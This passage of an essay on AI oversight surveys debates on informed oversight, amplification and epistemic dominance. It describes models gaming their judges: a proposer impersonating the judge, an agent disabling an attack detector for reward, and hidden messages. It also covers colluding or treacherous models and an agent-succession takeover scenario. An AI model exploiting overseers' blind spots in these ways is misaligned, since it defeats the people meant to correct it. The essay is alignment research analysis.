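so a larger n favours the solutions the judge likes best. On ten programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's approval and lowered the solutions' real accuracy, as Armstrong's argument predicts. On a set of grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Selection for approval therefore does harm only where the judge's favourites tend to be wrong.

Adding a critique to each programming solution removed the harm. Typical critiques and the ones that most damaged the proposer's case made no measurable difference to the result relative to each other. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a critic without training of its own was no better than no critic. One possible explanation is that selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, while a proposer in a long training run can also learn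 new tricks, including ways around a critic that never changes. Arcadia's main analysis used only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from better critiques.

The DeepMind baseline supports the central step of Armstrong's argument. The proposer impersonated the judge more and more, without being told to, because the judge rewarded it. Debate partly addresses this problem by rewarding another model for exposing the proposer, whereas all of Armstrong's assistants gain from H's approval. But training also rewards the critic for being persuasive, and a word limit was needed to restrain this.

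A more capable judge may only delay the point at which the model learns to exploit it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. The evidence so far is consistent with this, since the proposer exploited the weakened judge sooner and Kirchner's larger verifiers mostly resisted exploitation for longer. The hypothesis remains untested for checkers larger than the model they check, because neither study used one.

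The later steps of Armstrong's argument also remain untested. He expects the damage to build up because each assistant helps to check the next, but the DeepMind team trained one model against one fixed judge. The team expects developers to use current models to reward future ones, which would be closer to the situation Armstrong describes. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, but the team calls this a mild test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't collude and to avoid teaching them to collude during training.

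One reply to Armstrong's post relies on the assistants' character instead of the checker's skill. A commenter explained that Christiano's scheme aims for assistants that try to be helpful and keep the user in control, which they may learn more reliably than a complete set of human values. The commenter added that this advantage might not be real. Even if it is, selection could gradually remove it whenever H accepts a manipulative plan more readily than an honest one.

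## Must the overseer know everything the model knows?

A model in training can exploit any of the checker's mistakes that it learns to predict. The most demanding response is to require a checker that knows everything the model knows, so that it makes no mistakes the model can predict. Paul Christiano has argued for something close to this in posts on "adequate" and "informed" oversight. In 2016 he named the difficulty of achieving it the informed oversight problem.

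### What the overseer has to estimate

An agent A takes an action y, and an overseer B rewards it with a score B(y). Let U(y) be how good the action really is by B's standards. Training teaches A to choose actions that it expects to score well, and B wants these to be the actions that A expects to be best. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition that ensures this: B(y) must be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict the errors in B's scores. One way to write the condition is

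E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every action y open to A,

where E_A is the average that A would expect given everything it knows.

The scores can still be wrong. If B misjudges paintings at random and A can't guess in which direction, A gains nothing from the errors and does best by painting well. But suppose A can either paint an original worth 6 points or copy a forgotten master. B would give the copy 0 if it recognised it, but it doesn't, so it gives the copy 9. A knows the picture is a copy worth 0 and expects 9 points for it anyway, so training will teach A to copy.

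The standard therefore depends on what the agent knows. If the agent knows little, the overseer can know fairly little too, but the overseer has to learn more as the agent does.

### How a smarter overseer can fail

Making B smarter doesn't solve the problem in Christiano's artwork example. B might be a better painter and critic than A and still never have seen the picture A copied. If A had looked the picture up, B could check a record of what A looked at, but if A memorised it during training, there is no such record and the information exists only somewhere in A's weights.

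In another of his examples, the agent, A, defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer, B, has all of A's observations, including every bit that crosses the network, but lacks A's understanding of them, so a harmful sequence of bits may look just like a harmless one to B. If B rewards A whenever there seems to have been no attack, A can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed one.

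A may also think of something that B doesn't. Suppose both examine the bank program from earlier, and B spends ten times as long on it. B considers rounding errors, negative amounts and expired sessions, while A happens to wonder what two simultaneous requests would do. Greater ability makes it more likely that B will think of this too, but doesn't guarantee it.

Arbital gives a cleaner example using a one-way function O, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. B wants a string of the form O(111x), where x can be any string. A picks an x, computes O(111x) and gives B the result. No matter how clever B is, it can't tell whether the result has the right form, but A can prove that it does by revealing x.

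Now suppose B wants a string that does not have this form for any short x. Revealing x would prove that A cheated, but an honest A has nothing comparable to reveal. The same problem arises with a picture of a cat that might contain a hidden message. A commenter on the Arbital article points out this difference and adds that real decisions usually have arguments on both sides, so the problem is to get A to supply the arguments against its own action. A reviewer who receives a report of "no flaws found" is in much the same position as B.

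### Punishing what the overseer rarely catches

An overseer with some chance of detecting a forbidden action may not need to know everything the model knows. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes increasing the penalty for a forbidden action as the chance of detecting it falls. His example is an agent that writes essays using a library too large for the overseer to search.

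Suppose the library has 10,000 books and B compares each essay with ten of them, chosen at random. If A copied one book, B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it. If an essay can earn at most 1 point and the penalty is K points, copying earns on average at most

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × K,

which is negative whenever K is above 999. An agent that understands the rule will therefore not copy, though B usually has no idea which book to check.

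This is a narrow exception to the demanding requirement. B has to know roughly how likely it is to detect an offence, and A has to take the penalty into account before experiencing it. An agent that learned only from its own rewards would copy about 1,000 times, on average, before the first penalty. For the one-way function, if x is 40 binary digits long, B would guess it correctly about once in a trillion attempts, so the penalty would have to be about a trillion times the normal reward.

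Saunders also points out that the penalties can distort A's choices when A isn't sure what counts as forbidden. An agent worried about accidental plagiarism might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer books resemble the result. It would also have reason to prefer actions that B would find hard to detect if they were forbidden. He suggests adjusting the penalty for each action to the estimated chance of detection, which would reduce these effects but not remove them.

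### An overseer built from copies of the model

The more general remedy is to show B how A reached its decision as well as the decision. Arbital notes that this works only if B understands something about how A's mind is organised. Christiano proposes building B from a human and many copies of the model, and having A share weights with another model that explains A's decisions. The copies would let B think for longer than A, and the shared weights would give B access to what A learned in training.

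This access could also help B defend itself. A defender normally has to guard against every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one weakness. If B can watch A choose a method of attack, B can concentrate on that method.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has described how the checking might work during training. Let M_i be the model after i steps, and suppose that training needs at least r steps to produce a successful attack on the overseer. A human assisted by many copies of M_i, written Amplify(H, M_i), inspects the next r − 1 versions. If this overseer finds an attack developing, developers retrain from the version just before it appeared. As long as training changes the model gradually, the overseer never has to understand a model much more advanced than the copies it uses.

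Such an overseer would be expensive. If it costs c times as much to run as the agent and checks a fraction f of the agent's actions, the total cost is 1 + cf times the cost of the agent alone. An overseer ten times as expensive as the agent adds 10% to the cost if it checks one action in a hundred, but makes the system eleven times as expensive if it checks every action. Christiano has said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach uncompetitive, so he relies on models that can learn from relatively few evaluations.

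The experiments by Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues used a crude version of this idea. The critics were copies of the proposer but saw only its answers and explanations. Elasky's critics still approved many wrong solutions. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's proposal, because the proposers may not have known those solutions were wrong either. A proper test would establish what the proposer knew and then check whether the overseer could find it out.

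### Does the failure cost safety or only usefulness?

Wei Dai, who has written several critiques of Christiano's scheme, asked him why B couldn't just give a low score to any action it didn't understand. A would then gain nothing from knowing more than B.

Christiano replied that this would rule out too much. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and B would never allow them. Amplification might eventually let B understand one of these actions, but by then the agent would be more capable and would have found others that were even harder to understand. Developers who used a less careful overseer would get more useful systems.

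Dai then asked why B couldn't observe that such an action worked and reward it for that. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because A may know why the action only appeared to work. The agent that disables the alarm gets excellent results by this standard. B also can't divide actions into those it understands and those it doesn't, because every action has some consequences B can foresee and others it can't.

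Dai next suggested that B ask how much it would approve of the action if B had thought of it. B would sometimes approve harmful actions, but it would have made the same mistakes if it had been in charge. Christiano thought the comparison failed because an overseer that devises a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works. But A searches for whatever B will approve of, and a powerful search can find actions that appeal to B for bad reasons. He conceded that a person who relied on such a search would face the same danger.

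The answer to Dai's question therefore depends on how B gives rewards. B's ignorance mostly makes the agent less useful if B rewards only benefits it can foresee, but makes the agent unsafe if B also rewards apparent success. In practice the two cases overlap, since even a cautious overseer will approve some actions because similar ones worked before. Dai objected that people reason this way too. Someone with an unreliable detector of network attacks might try several defences and keep using one that happens to blind the detector. That is a fair point, but an agent that tries far more actions than a person will find such a defence more often.

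How much the overseer must know also depends on the training method. If A learns to imitate the overseer's answers, B doesn't have to judge how good A's own answers are. Christiano agreed that informed oversight would then not be needed to give A the right goal, though it would still be needed to check that A had learned that goal. Hubinger favours imitation, while Christiano wants to keep reinforcement learning available because giving it up might make the system much less capable.

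### Why early rounds lean on the human

Dai also described a danger that doesn't require A to know anything B doesn't. While thinking about an unrelated subject, A might trigger a flaw in B's judgement and receive a high reward. Training would then encourage the same line of thought. A would have no plan to deceive B, so B could read all of A's thoughts without finding one. The proposer in the DeepMind study may have started impersonating the judge in a similar way.

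Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern but gave several reasons for hope. An overseer that inspects successive versions of the model might notice the habit forming. It also doesn't need to be certain about every model, because developers can retrain any model it finds unclear until it becomes easier to understand. Finally, he expected the most worrying attacks to come from the model itself, because the training process would be less sophisticated than the model.

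Dai replied that even a simple training process could find every weakness in the overseer if it had enough computing power. Also, in the early rounds the overseer consists of models that aren't very capable. Hubinger answered that these rounds would depend more on the human, who would need tools good enough to understand simple models without much help. He expected the human to drop out fairly soon, once the model had learned to divide up questions. The human's competence therefore matters most at the start, when the models are simplest, and a mistake then could affect every later overseer.

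Hubinger said it was still a very open question how the overseer would look for attacks. Until someone answers it, the assumption that each overseer can inspect its successor is the weakest part of the plan.

### All of the model's knowledge, or only what bears on harm?

Dai suggested that B might need to understand A only well enough to be sure it wasn't doing anything malicious. Christiano's requirement is broader. B has to find out everything A knows about how good a proposed action is, including facts that make the action useless or second-rate as well as those that make it harmful. But B doesn't need to know how every part of A works.

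He illustrated the difference with linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though the user would have struggled to produce it by hand. An overseer may likewise trust an intuition just because it has worked before. The overseer needs to know more only if the intuition contains further information that past successes can't confirm.

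Christiano's example was the mathematician Ramanujan, who often knew that a theorem was true long before anyone had a proof. People who check some of his theorems and find them correct may reasonably trust him on others. But suppose there are two possibilities: either he is always right (R), or he is right only when someone can check (C). Both predict that every check will succeed, so

P(R | checks) / P(C | checks) = P(R) / P(C),

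however many checks people make. If R was ten times as likely as C to begin with, it is still ten times as likely after a million successful checks, which leaves a 9% chance of C. Dai worried that the chance could be close to 50%, and that a scheme with many rounds would have to take this risk again and again. Even at 9%, if the risk were independent in each round, the chance of avoiding C for ten rounds would be only about 39%.

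Christiano questioned the 50% figure and said that C would probably not be catastrophic in itself. A source that is unreliable where nobody can check may just make ordinary mistakes. The danger comes from a source that tells the truth to earn trust it plans to exploit later. Its answers look the same until then, so B would have to know what was going on inside it. Dai is therefore partly right that harm matters most, but B can't limit its search to harmful knowledge in advance, because it may not be able to tell which knowledge is harmful without finding out what A knows.

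Even knowing everything A knows might not be enough. A model could behave well until it sees the factors of some enormous number that nobody can yet factor, and then act against its users. It might not know this about itself, in which case B could not discover it from the model's present beliefs. Christiano proposes having another model search for situations in which A would behave badly. The second model would not have to factor the number to describe a situation in which somebody had done so.

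### Can the whole know what no part understands?

Christiano's overseer is supposed to know more than any of the copies that make it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, objected that the good intentions of the parts might not carry over to the whole. He compared the scheme to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Similarly, honest clerks who each carry out one step of a calculation can't make sure the calculation serves a good purpose if none of them knows what it is for.

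Christiano replied that he doesn't assume good parts make a good whole. He thinks systems go wrong because of particular pressures, such as a search for actions that win approval. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that if the combined system did start such a search, the original problem would return.

Yudkowsky proposed a test case in which workers know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He asked whether any number of them, working in sequence, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. He thought they could do so only by following instructions they didn't understand, and would then have no way to tell whether the result was good. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how well people can divide up thinking,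 and hoped experiments on simpler tasks would settle it.

In the deception tests by Xu and colleagues, the model that split up the questions left out the one that mattered, which gives Yudkowsky's worry some support. But the tests used only one model and one way of dividing questions, and a better division might have included the missing question.

Yudkowsky also argued that amplification can't take a system beyond its own ability to judge. A Go program may play better with more time per move, but only up to a point. Without an outside signal of who won, training it to imitate its own slower play can't take it past that point. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting the human think for as long as they like, but he believes that people with enough time would reach good enough answers.

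Another objection concerns side effects. It's easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would do only what that person would do. But imitating something can take more ability than outperforming it. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pen and paper to match its answers. A model able to imitate people that closely might already be dangerous, and developers would have to train it before they had an overseer able to check it.

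Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic and said he had never relied on it. He relies instead on a smarter overseer, with insight into the weaker agent's thinking, to notice the hidden signals, and on methods for finding situations in which the agent would behave badly. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". So Yudkowsky's objection makes the demanding requirement more important to the scheme, which has to rely on informed oversight because it can't rely on perfect imitation.

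### The king and his ministers

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong compares the human in a late round to a king with all-seeing ministers, because the human depends on assistants for summaries and predictions. The king signs every decision, but in practice the ministers make it. The human can't use the assistants to check one another either, because the same assistants that recommend a plan also assess its side effects.

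Armstrong thinks honest ministers wouldn't fully solve this, because the king's wishes are vague and contradictory. If he values friendship but has never defined it in detail, somebody has to fill in the gaps, and the result may be an empty ritual that is still called friendship. The order in which he is asked questions could also determine which of two conflicting values he gives up. If the king has no settled view, the overseer can't find the correct answer by learning more about the world.

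*My understanding of how IDA works*, an account of repeated amplification and distillation, describes a similar arrangement as the intended result. By the later rounds, a team of earlier models rates each action as the user, Hugh, would rate it if he had a vast amount of time and a team of philosophical advisers. The models might still ask him whether he likes chocolate, but he is relaxing on the beach and has no overall view of their strategy. In both accounts the human decides in name only, but they differ on whether the models' verdicts would still be his. In this more hopeful account, Hugh doesn't need to understand the plan as long as the models faithfully work out what he would think of it.

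A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that people could inspect the work, since amplification breaks it into many tasks that a human can understand. People might also separate out the moral questions and examine those more carefully. The commenter admitted that this gets harder after distillation, when a single model replaces the visible network of questions and answers.

If every part of the overseer had to know everything the model knows, there would be no point in dividing the work. Armstrong points out that even a simple task can depend on its wider context. Running over a pigeon on the way to an important meeting might be acceptable in a city with too many pigeons, but not if it is the last passenger pigeon. A copy that had to recognise every such case would need the full context of its task, and would then be doing the work of the whole overseer.

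The requirement therefore applies to the combined overseer. The human can know less than the model, and so can each copy, provided that the final verdict reflects what they find out together. If two copies each understand one of the two crucial passages in the bank program but nobody connects the passages, the overseer will still approve the program.

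## How can "more capable" be defined for an amplified overseer?

An overseer made of a person and many copies of a model is supposed to be more capable than the model it checks. Test scores can't establish this for the work that matters most, because nobody has an answer key for it. Christiano has proposed two definitions that don't need one. Under the first, from 2016, one system is better than another if people are happier with it. Under the second, an overseer is good enough if an observer who knew what both the overseer and the model believed would always side with the overseer.

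### Ranking systems by preference

Christiano describes an AI system as a policy, a rule that turns its observations into an answer or an action. He writes A ⪰ B when we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation we think we might really face.

Amplification turns a policy A into a new policy, A⁺, by giving a person a fixed time, say a day, to use A and any other tools. In one of Christiano's examples, A can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but the person can ask it how much of each dissolves in a litre and compare the answers.

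One round may not achieve much, so the definition also covers chains of rounds. Let 𝒜 be the set of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as those a ten-layer neural network can implement. A policy C is reachable from A if

A⁺ ⪰ C,

or if some intermediate policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from a policy that does nothing at all.

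A commenter pointed out that amplifying the worse of two policies may give the better result. Suppose policy D gives users better answers than policy B, but B is better at dividing a question into parts. The amplified version of B, B⁺, could then outperform D⁺. Developers therefore can't rely on a ranking based on users' satisfaction to decide which policy to build on, and the commenter saw no practical way to choose.

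The ranking also leaves many pairs unranked. If we prefer A on legal questions and B on surgery, neither A ⪰ B nor B ⪰ A holds. Another commenter suggested comparing how happy we would be on average across the situations we expect. That would rank almost every pair, but a policy could rank higher despite being disastrous in one situation in a thousand.

### What no amount of amplification can reach

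Christiano calls a barrier to amplification an obstruction, which divides the set of policies 𝒜 into two groups, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces one as good as any policy in 𝓗. If amplification cannot reach some policy, there must be an obstruction.

He gives an artificial example in which the barrier is certain. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a string's value is to give the person the string, one bit per second, and ask. If the amplification procedure takes N seconds, it can't find the value for any string longer than N bits.

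With N = 3, for example, the procedure can look up f for the 14 strings of one, two or three bits but for none of the 16 strings of four bits. Splitting a long string between several copies of the person doesn't help, because f is random and its value for the whole string can't be inferred from its values for the parts. Further rounds don't help either. The group 𝓛 contains the policies that need f only for strings of up to N bits, and a person who consults assistants from 𝓛 and can add only values of f for such strings produces another policy in 𝓛. A longer procedure would only raise the limit on string length.

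Whether this matters depends on what f contains. If its values are only random bits, any other random bits would be as good. If they record what the person cares about, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, since an agent can avoid anything terrible and leave people in control without knowing in detail what they care about. A commenter was less sure, because an agent with a crude idea of "terrible" could do great harm before slower humans used their control. Christiano considers the worst case to be that f contains practical know-how, such as how to make accurate predictions, because systems that had it might outcompete the amplified one.

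In his other example, which is closer to real work, a team has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. A day may be too short to learn the mathematics and then the physics, in which case the team would have to write correctly about a theory that no member understands.

Christiano thinks this is hard but doesn't claim it is impossible. Unlike a random function, physics has structure that a team might exploit, for instance by passing on rules that the next person can apply without knowing why they work. He and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement about workers who know only arithmetic. Yudkowsky's overall objection, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, is that he sees no concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts work at once. For example, giving each worker a year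 instead of a day would make the textbook much easier but the overseer far slower.

### Being happy with work we can't judge

Christiano wants AI systems to improve on human judgement and explicitly doesn't want them to do only what looks good to people. So it's odd to rank them by how happy people are with their work. Suppose two models each write the bank program, and only one version allows the double withdrawal. A reviewer who can't find the defect will be equally happy with both, or may even prefer the defective version if its comments are clearer.

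"Happy" could instead mean how happy we would be if we understood the work completely. The ranking would then order the two programs correctly, but only someone who already had an excellent overseer could use it. In the textbook example, physicists could rank two drafts, but the people writing them could not.

Christiano asks whether we can define good behaviour for the policies in 𝓗, which amplification can't reach. One commenter found the question circular, since drawing the line between 𝓛 and 𝓗 already requires a ranking from better to worse. The random function avoids this difficulty because it has definite values and the procedure clearly lacks the time to find them. So the definition can show that a given amplification method will fail at a task, but it helps little in deciding whether an overseer has done well on work that people can't judge.

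### Can a system be aligned apart from what it can do?

Christiano's plan assumes that developers can make a system more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning that it still tries to do what people want. Stuart Armstrong doubts that capability and alignment can be separated. In *ALBA*, a critique of the version of Christiano's scheme called ALBA, he imagines a reward r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A human trains an agent, which helps to train a more powerful one, and so on. At best, the rewards they use approach r.

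Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over, and the earlier agents approve because they have the same goal. The powerful agent then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances, where maximising r no longer makes people happy. The agents' goals never changed, so it's hard to say when they stopped being aligned. It could have been when the powerful agent appeared, when the first agent appeared, or even when the human didn't think about extraordinary circumstances. Armstrong concludes that "aligned" has no clear meaning unless we also say how capable the agent is.

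Christiano replied that an aligned agent is one that is "doing its best" to do what we want, however competent it is. If it's clear to humans that maximising r would harm them, an agent that hands r to its successor has already failed to do its best. He conceded that this could still happen, since an agent might not know how to tell its successor to leave humans in control, or might behave unexpectedly in new situations. He wanted to deal with these problems one at a time, and accepted that the idea of "doing its best" might fail when someone tries to make it precise.

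Another commenter thought the usual outcome would be a reward that harms people in ways they notice only later. Christiano answered that he can try his best to help someone without knowing what they really want, and that this would be enough to avoid catastrophe. His answer is plausible for an assistant that stops to ask when it is unsure, but less so for one that confidently misunderstands the person and acts before anyone notices.

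Christiano's distinction still holds despite Armstrong's example, because trying to help is different from being able to help, just as a critic's trustworthiness is different from its competence. But Armstrong's argument exposes a weakness in the preference ranking. Whether A ⪰ B depends on the situations we think might arise, and a more capable system can create situations nobody considered. A ranking made before deployment may then no longer apply.

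A commenter defending the scheme said that amplification itself should prepare each overseer for stranger circumstances, since it lets the overseer consider more consequences than a human could. The commenter admitted that nobody had a definition of "better", and that the best anyone could do was look at the amplification process and say "yep, that should do better".

### Working out what a system believes

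In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano compares systems by what they believe. The overseer, A, answers questions, and its answers count as its beliefs. For example, A believes there are probably infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two if it says so when asked. This definition wouldn't work for a system that lies or knows only another language, but an overseer is useful only for what it is able and willing to state.

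The model under review may hide its knowledge or be unable to express it. Christiano calls the model C, for computation, because it could be any program. One way to ascribe beliefs to C is to accept its answers. Another is to assume it has a goal and work out what it must believe to act as it does. For example, a chess program's moves might imply that it thinks a certain line of play wins for black. A third way is to look at what C's output depends on. If C prints 1 for the number 113,327, and would have printed 0 if that number weren't prime, then in a sense C knows the number is prime.

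These methods can give different results for the same program. The chess program's moves reveal beliefs about chess if it's trying to win, but beliefs about people if it's trying to play like a person. Christiano requires the overseer to be better informed than C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs.

When a reader asked whether a program that adds numbers really has beliefs about addition, he said the question didn't need to have a true answer. Anyone can ascribe silly beliefs to the program, such as views on what would please God, but these don't make the overseer's job harder because the program has done no work that would make them accurate.

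### Two forecasters

Suppose the overseer assigns a 0.9 probability that the bank program allows a double withdrawal, while the model that wrote it assigns 0.3. If the overseer is better informed in Christiano's sense, an observer who hears both figures should also assign 0.9.

Let 𝔼¹[X] be the overseer's expectation of some quantity X, 𝔼²[X] the model's and 𝔼[X] the observer's. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 or 0 and the expectation is a probability. From the observer's point of view, the overseer's beliefs epistemically dominate the model's if

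𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹,𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹,𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. A bounded quantity is one that stays within fixed limits, and Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer expects the overseer's estimate to be.

In the example, let Φ be the information that the overseer's probability is within 0.01 of 0.9 and the model's is within 0.01 of 0.3. The right side must then be between 0.89 and 0.91, so the left side must be too. An observer who averages the two probabilities and assigns 0.6 believes that the model's probability reflects something the overseer missed, so the overseer doesn't dominate the model.

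An overseer can be well calibrated and still fail this test. Suppose it gave a 0.9 probability that each of 10,000 programs had a certain defect, and 9,000 of them did. For 1,000 of these programs, the model gave a probability of 0.3, and 700 of those had the defect. If the overseer gives 0.9 for a new program and the model gives 0.3, an observer who knows this record should give 0.7. If the overseer dominated the model, the observer would expect about 900 defective programs in that group of 1,000, and about 90% in any other group picked out by a nice property of the two sets of beliefs.

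The equation can also be written as

𝔼[X − 𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹,𝔼²)] = 0.

In other words, knowing what the model believes doesn't help the observer predict the overseer's errors. Here the observer must be unable to predict them, whereas the informed oversight problem required this of the agent.

Christiano uses "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and open in the product topology. Such a property can constrain only finitely many of the forecasts and must leave each of them a small margin. For example, it can require a forecast to be within 0.01 of 0.9, but not exactly 0.9. The restriction matters because X might depend on the overseer's forecast. Suppose X is 1 if the overseer's probability for X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. An observer who learns that the overseer's probability is 0.4 knows that X is 1, and so can't agree with the overseer. Christiano considers the restriction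 the weakest that could avoid such paradoxes and isn't sure that the definition is exactly right.

### Why not require more accuracy?

For an overseer, being better informed can't mean being more accurate on every question, because even someone who knows strictly more can be less accurate on some. Suppose a die lands on 2. One person knows nothing about the result, and another knows it is even. Asked whether it is at least 4, the first gives a probability of 1/2, and the second gives 2/3, because two of the three even numbers are at least 4. The true answer is no, so the person who knows more is further from the truth, even though neither made a mistake.

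Epistemic dominance avoids this because it depends on whom an observer should trust before knowing how the die landed, not on who turns out to be closer on each question. An observer who hears both forecasts should trust the person who knows that the number is even.

The observer's trust also depends on how the overseer reached its answers. One program might calculate a result carefully, while another contains a guess that happens to be correct. They give the same answer, but the observer may have good reason to trust only the first.

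An observer can trust an overseer and be wrong, and Christiano accepts this. He wants a method that removes our present reasons to expect disaster, even if it can't guarantee that none will happen. When a reader asked what "expect" meant, he said the condition was much stronger than a fixed probability of failure. If C is planning something and the overseer can't tell, the fact that C is planning it should not be evidence, for the observer, that something bad is about to happen. If C designs a computer with a back door that an attacker could really use, the overseer should know about it.

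C can still be lucky, for example by relying on an assumption that the overseer thinks is silly but that turns out to be true. This is more serious if developers choose from many plans. If each of 1,000 plans has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the overseer by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one would. Christiano addresses this by treating the search for a plan as part of C, so that the overseer has to dominate the whole process, including the selection. If this condition had held in the DeepMind experiment, the judge would have taken into account that training favours solutions that exploit it.

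### An overseer matched to the model

No single overseer can epistemically dominate every computation, because there will always be a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C, from the observer's point of view and in a given language for questions and answers.

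In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. For instance, a longer debate might be enough for every computation up to a certain complexity. Proofs about debate also measure competence as computing power. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share the network's weights and internal activity throughout training.

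Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with only a modest slowdown. In a reply to a reader, he described the kind of result he has in mind, in which a version of HCH with a budget of kn would dominate the same version with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 3, an overseer would need three times the budget of the system it checks, however large that system was. Without such a limit, the definition would be much easier to satisfy, because one could always demand a vastly more powerful overseer.

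Under this definition, the combined overseer must be more capable than the model, but perhaps only by a constant factor. Christiano even expects to restrict what the human in the overseer sees, because arbitrarily complicated inputs may lead people to behave badly.

### Heuristics that work for no known reason

A definition based on trust is harder to satisfy than it may seem, because an observer may trust C's methods over the overseer's without understanding them, if they have worked well. Suppose C searches through simple programs, finds one that labels thousands of photographs correctly, and runs it on a new photograph. We expect the program to be right about the new photograph too. The overseer must therefore know whatever the program has detected in that photograph, even if nobody can explain how the program works.

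Christiano examines how hard this would be for different kinds of program. The easiest is one that reasons from explicit rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can test the rules against past results. Suppose it initially puts the odds against a set of rules at 1,000 to 1. The rules then predict 20 yes-or-no answers correctly, which would happen by chance about once in a million times (1 in 2²⁰). The odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour, and the overseer can apply the rules itself to reach the same conclusions as C.

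A program that makes predictions by simulating every atom in a room is harder. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation may contain a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer needs a hypothesis that translates atoms into facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding one won't be much harder than finding the simulation. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a model predicts what Alice will say next. The model may represent her thoughts in detail without being able to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano thinks AI systems will very plausibly build up important knowledge of this kind.

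The hardest case is a program whose way of reasoning is unlike any that people use. Christiano's example predicts whether the stock market will rise by building a large table of numbers, M. Each row and column corresponds to some unknown fact X(i), which is 1 if true and 0 if false, and X(0) is the fact that the market will rise. The entry M(i, j) plays the role of the expected value of X(i)X(j), which is the probability that both facts are true. The table has to satisfy rules that real probabilities would satisfy. If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), for example, then

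M(i, j) ≤ M(i, k).

The program chooses the table with the largest log determinant among those that fit the rules. It then gives M(0, 0) as its probability that the market will rise.

If these forecasts are good, the other entries may also contain accurate beliefs about the world, but none of the rows is labeled. The overseer has to work out what X(7) refers to and whether to believe the entry, even though past results directly confirm only the market forecasts.

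Christiano hopes a careful reasoner could do this. The right labels would explain both why the table's rules agree with known facts and why the forecasts succeed. With the wrong labels, at least one of these would be a coincidence. He calls this argument speculative and says he has no formal theory of reasoning that would make it precise. He is more optimistic about a system that deliberately designs another one, because an overseer that understands the first system's reasons for trusting its design can use them too.

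The definition is therefore hardest to meet where people can help least. In the bank program, someone can at least show the reviewer two lines of code. There may be no comparable evidence for a heuristic that works when no one can explain why.

### The gaps in the definition

Christiano says the word "reasonable" is the biggest source of vagueness. The method of ascribing beliefs shouldn't do the hard work itself. A program that answers yes to every question would also say yes when asked whether a difficult theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the program knows the theorem is true. Christiano has no general rule for what is reasonable and relies on examples like the chess program.

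A commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs alone. A chess move that loses a queen may come from a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. To tell them apart, an interpreter has to assume something about how the player reasons. Christiano avoids part of this problem by requiring the overseer to do better than every reasonable interpretation, but somebody still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable. If the list is too short, an overseer could meet the definition and still miss what C knows. If the list includes an interpretation that credits C with every logical consequence of the facts it has, no overseer could meet the definition.

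The definition also depends on the observer. Christiano points out that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Developers could therefore conclude, based on their own beliefs, that their system serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree.

This dependence has an awkward consequence. Suppose the observer thinks of a random number and tells nobody. The overseer can't know it, so the observer won't defer to the overseer about it, and the overseer fails the definition because of a trivial fact. A reader suggested replacing the condition with

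𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹,𝔼²)],

so that once the observer knows the overseer's estimate of X, further information about the two sets of beliefs makes no difference. The observer could then take their own private knowledge into account.

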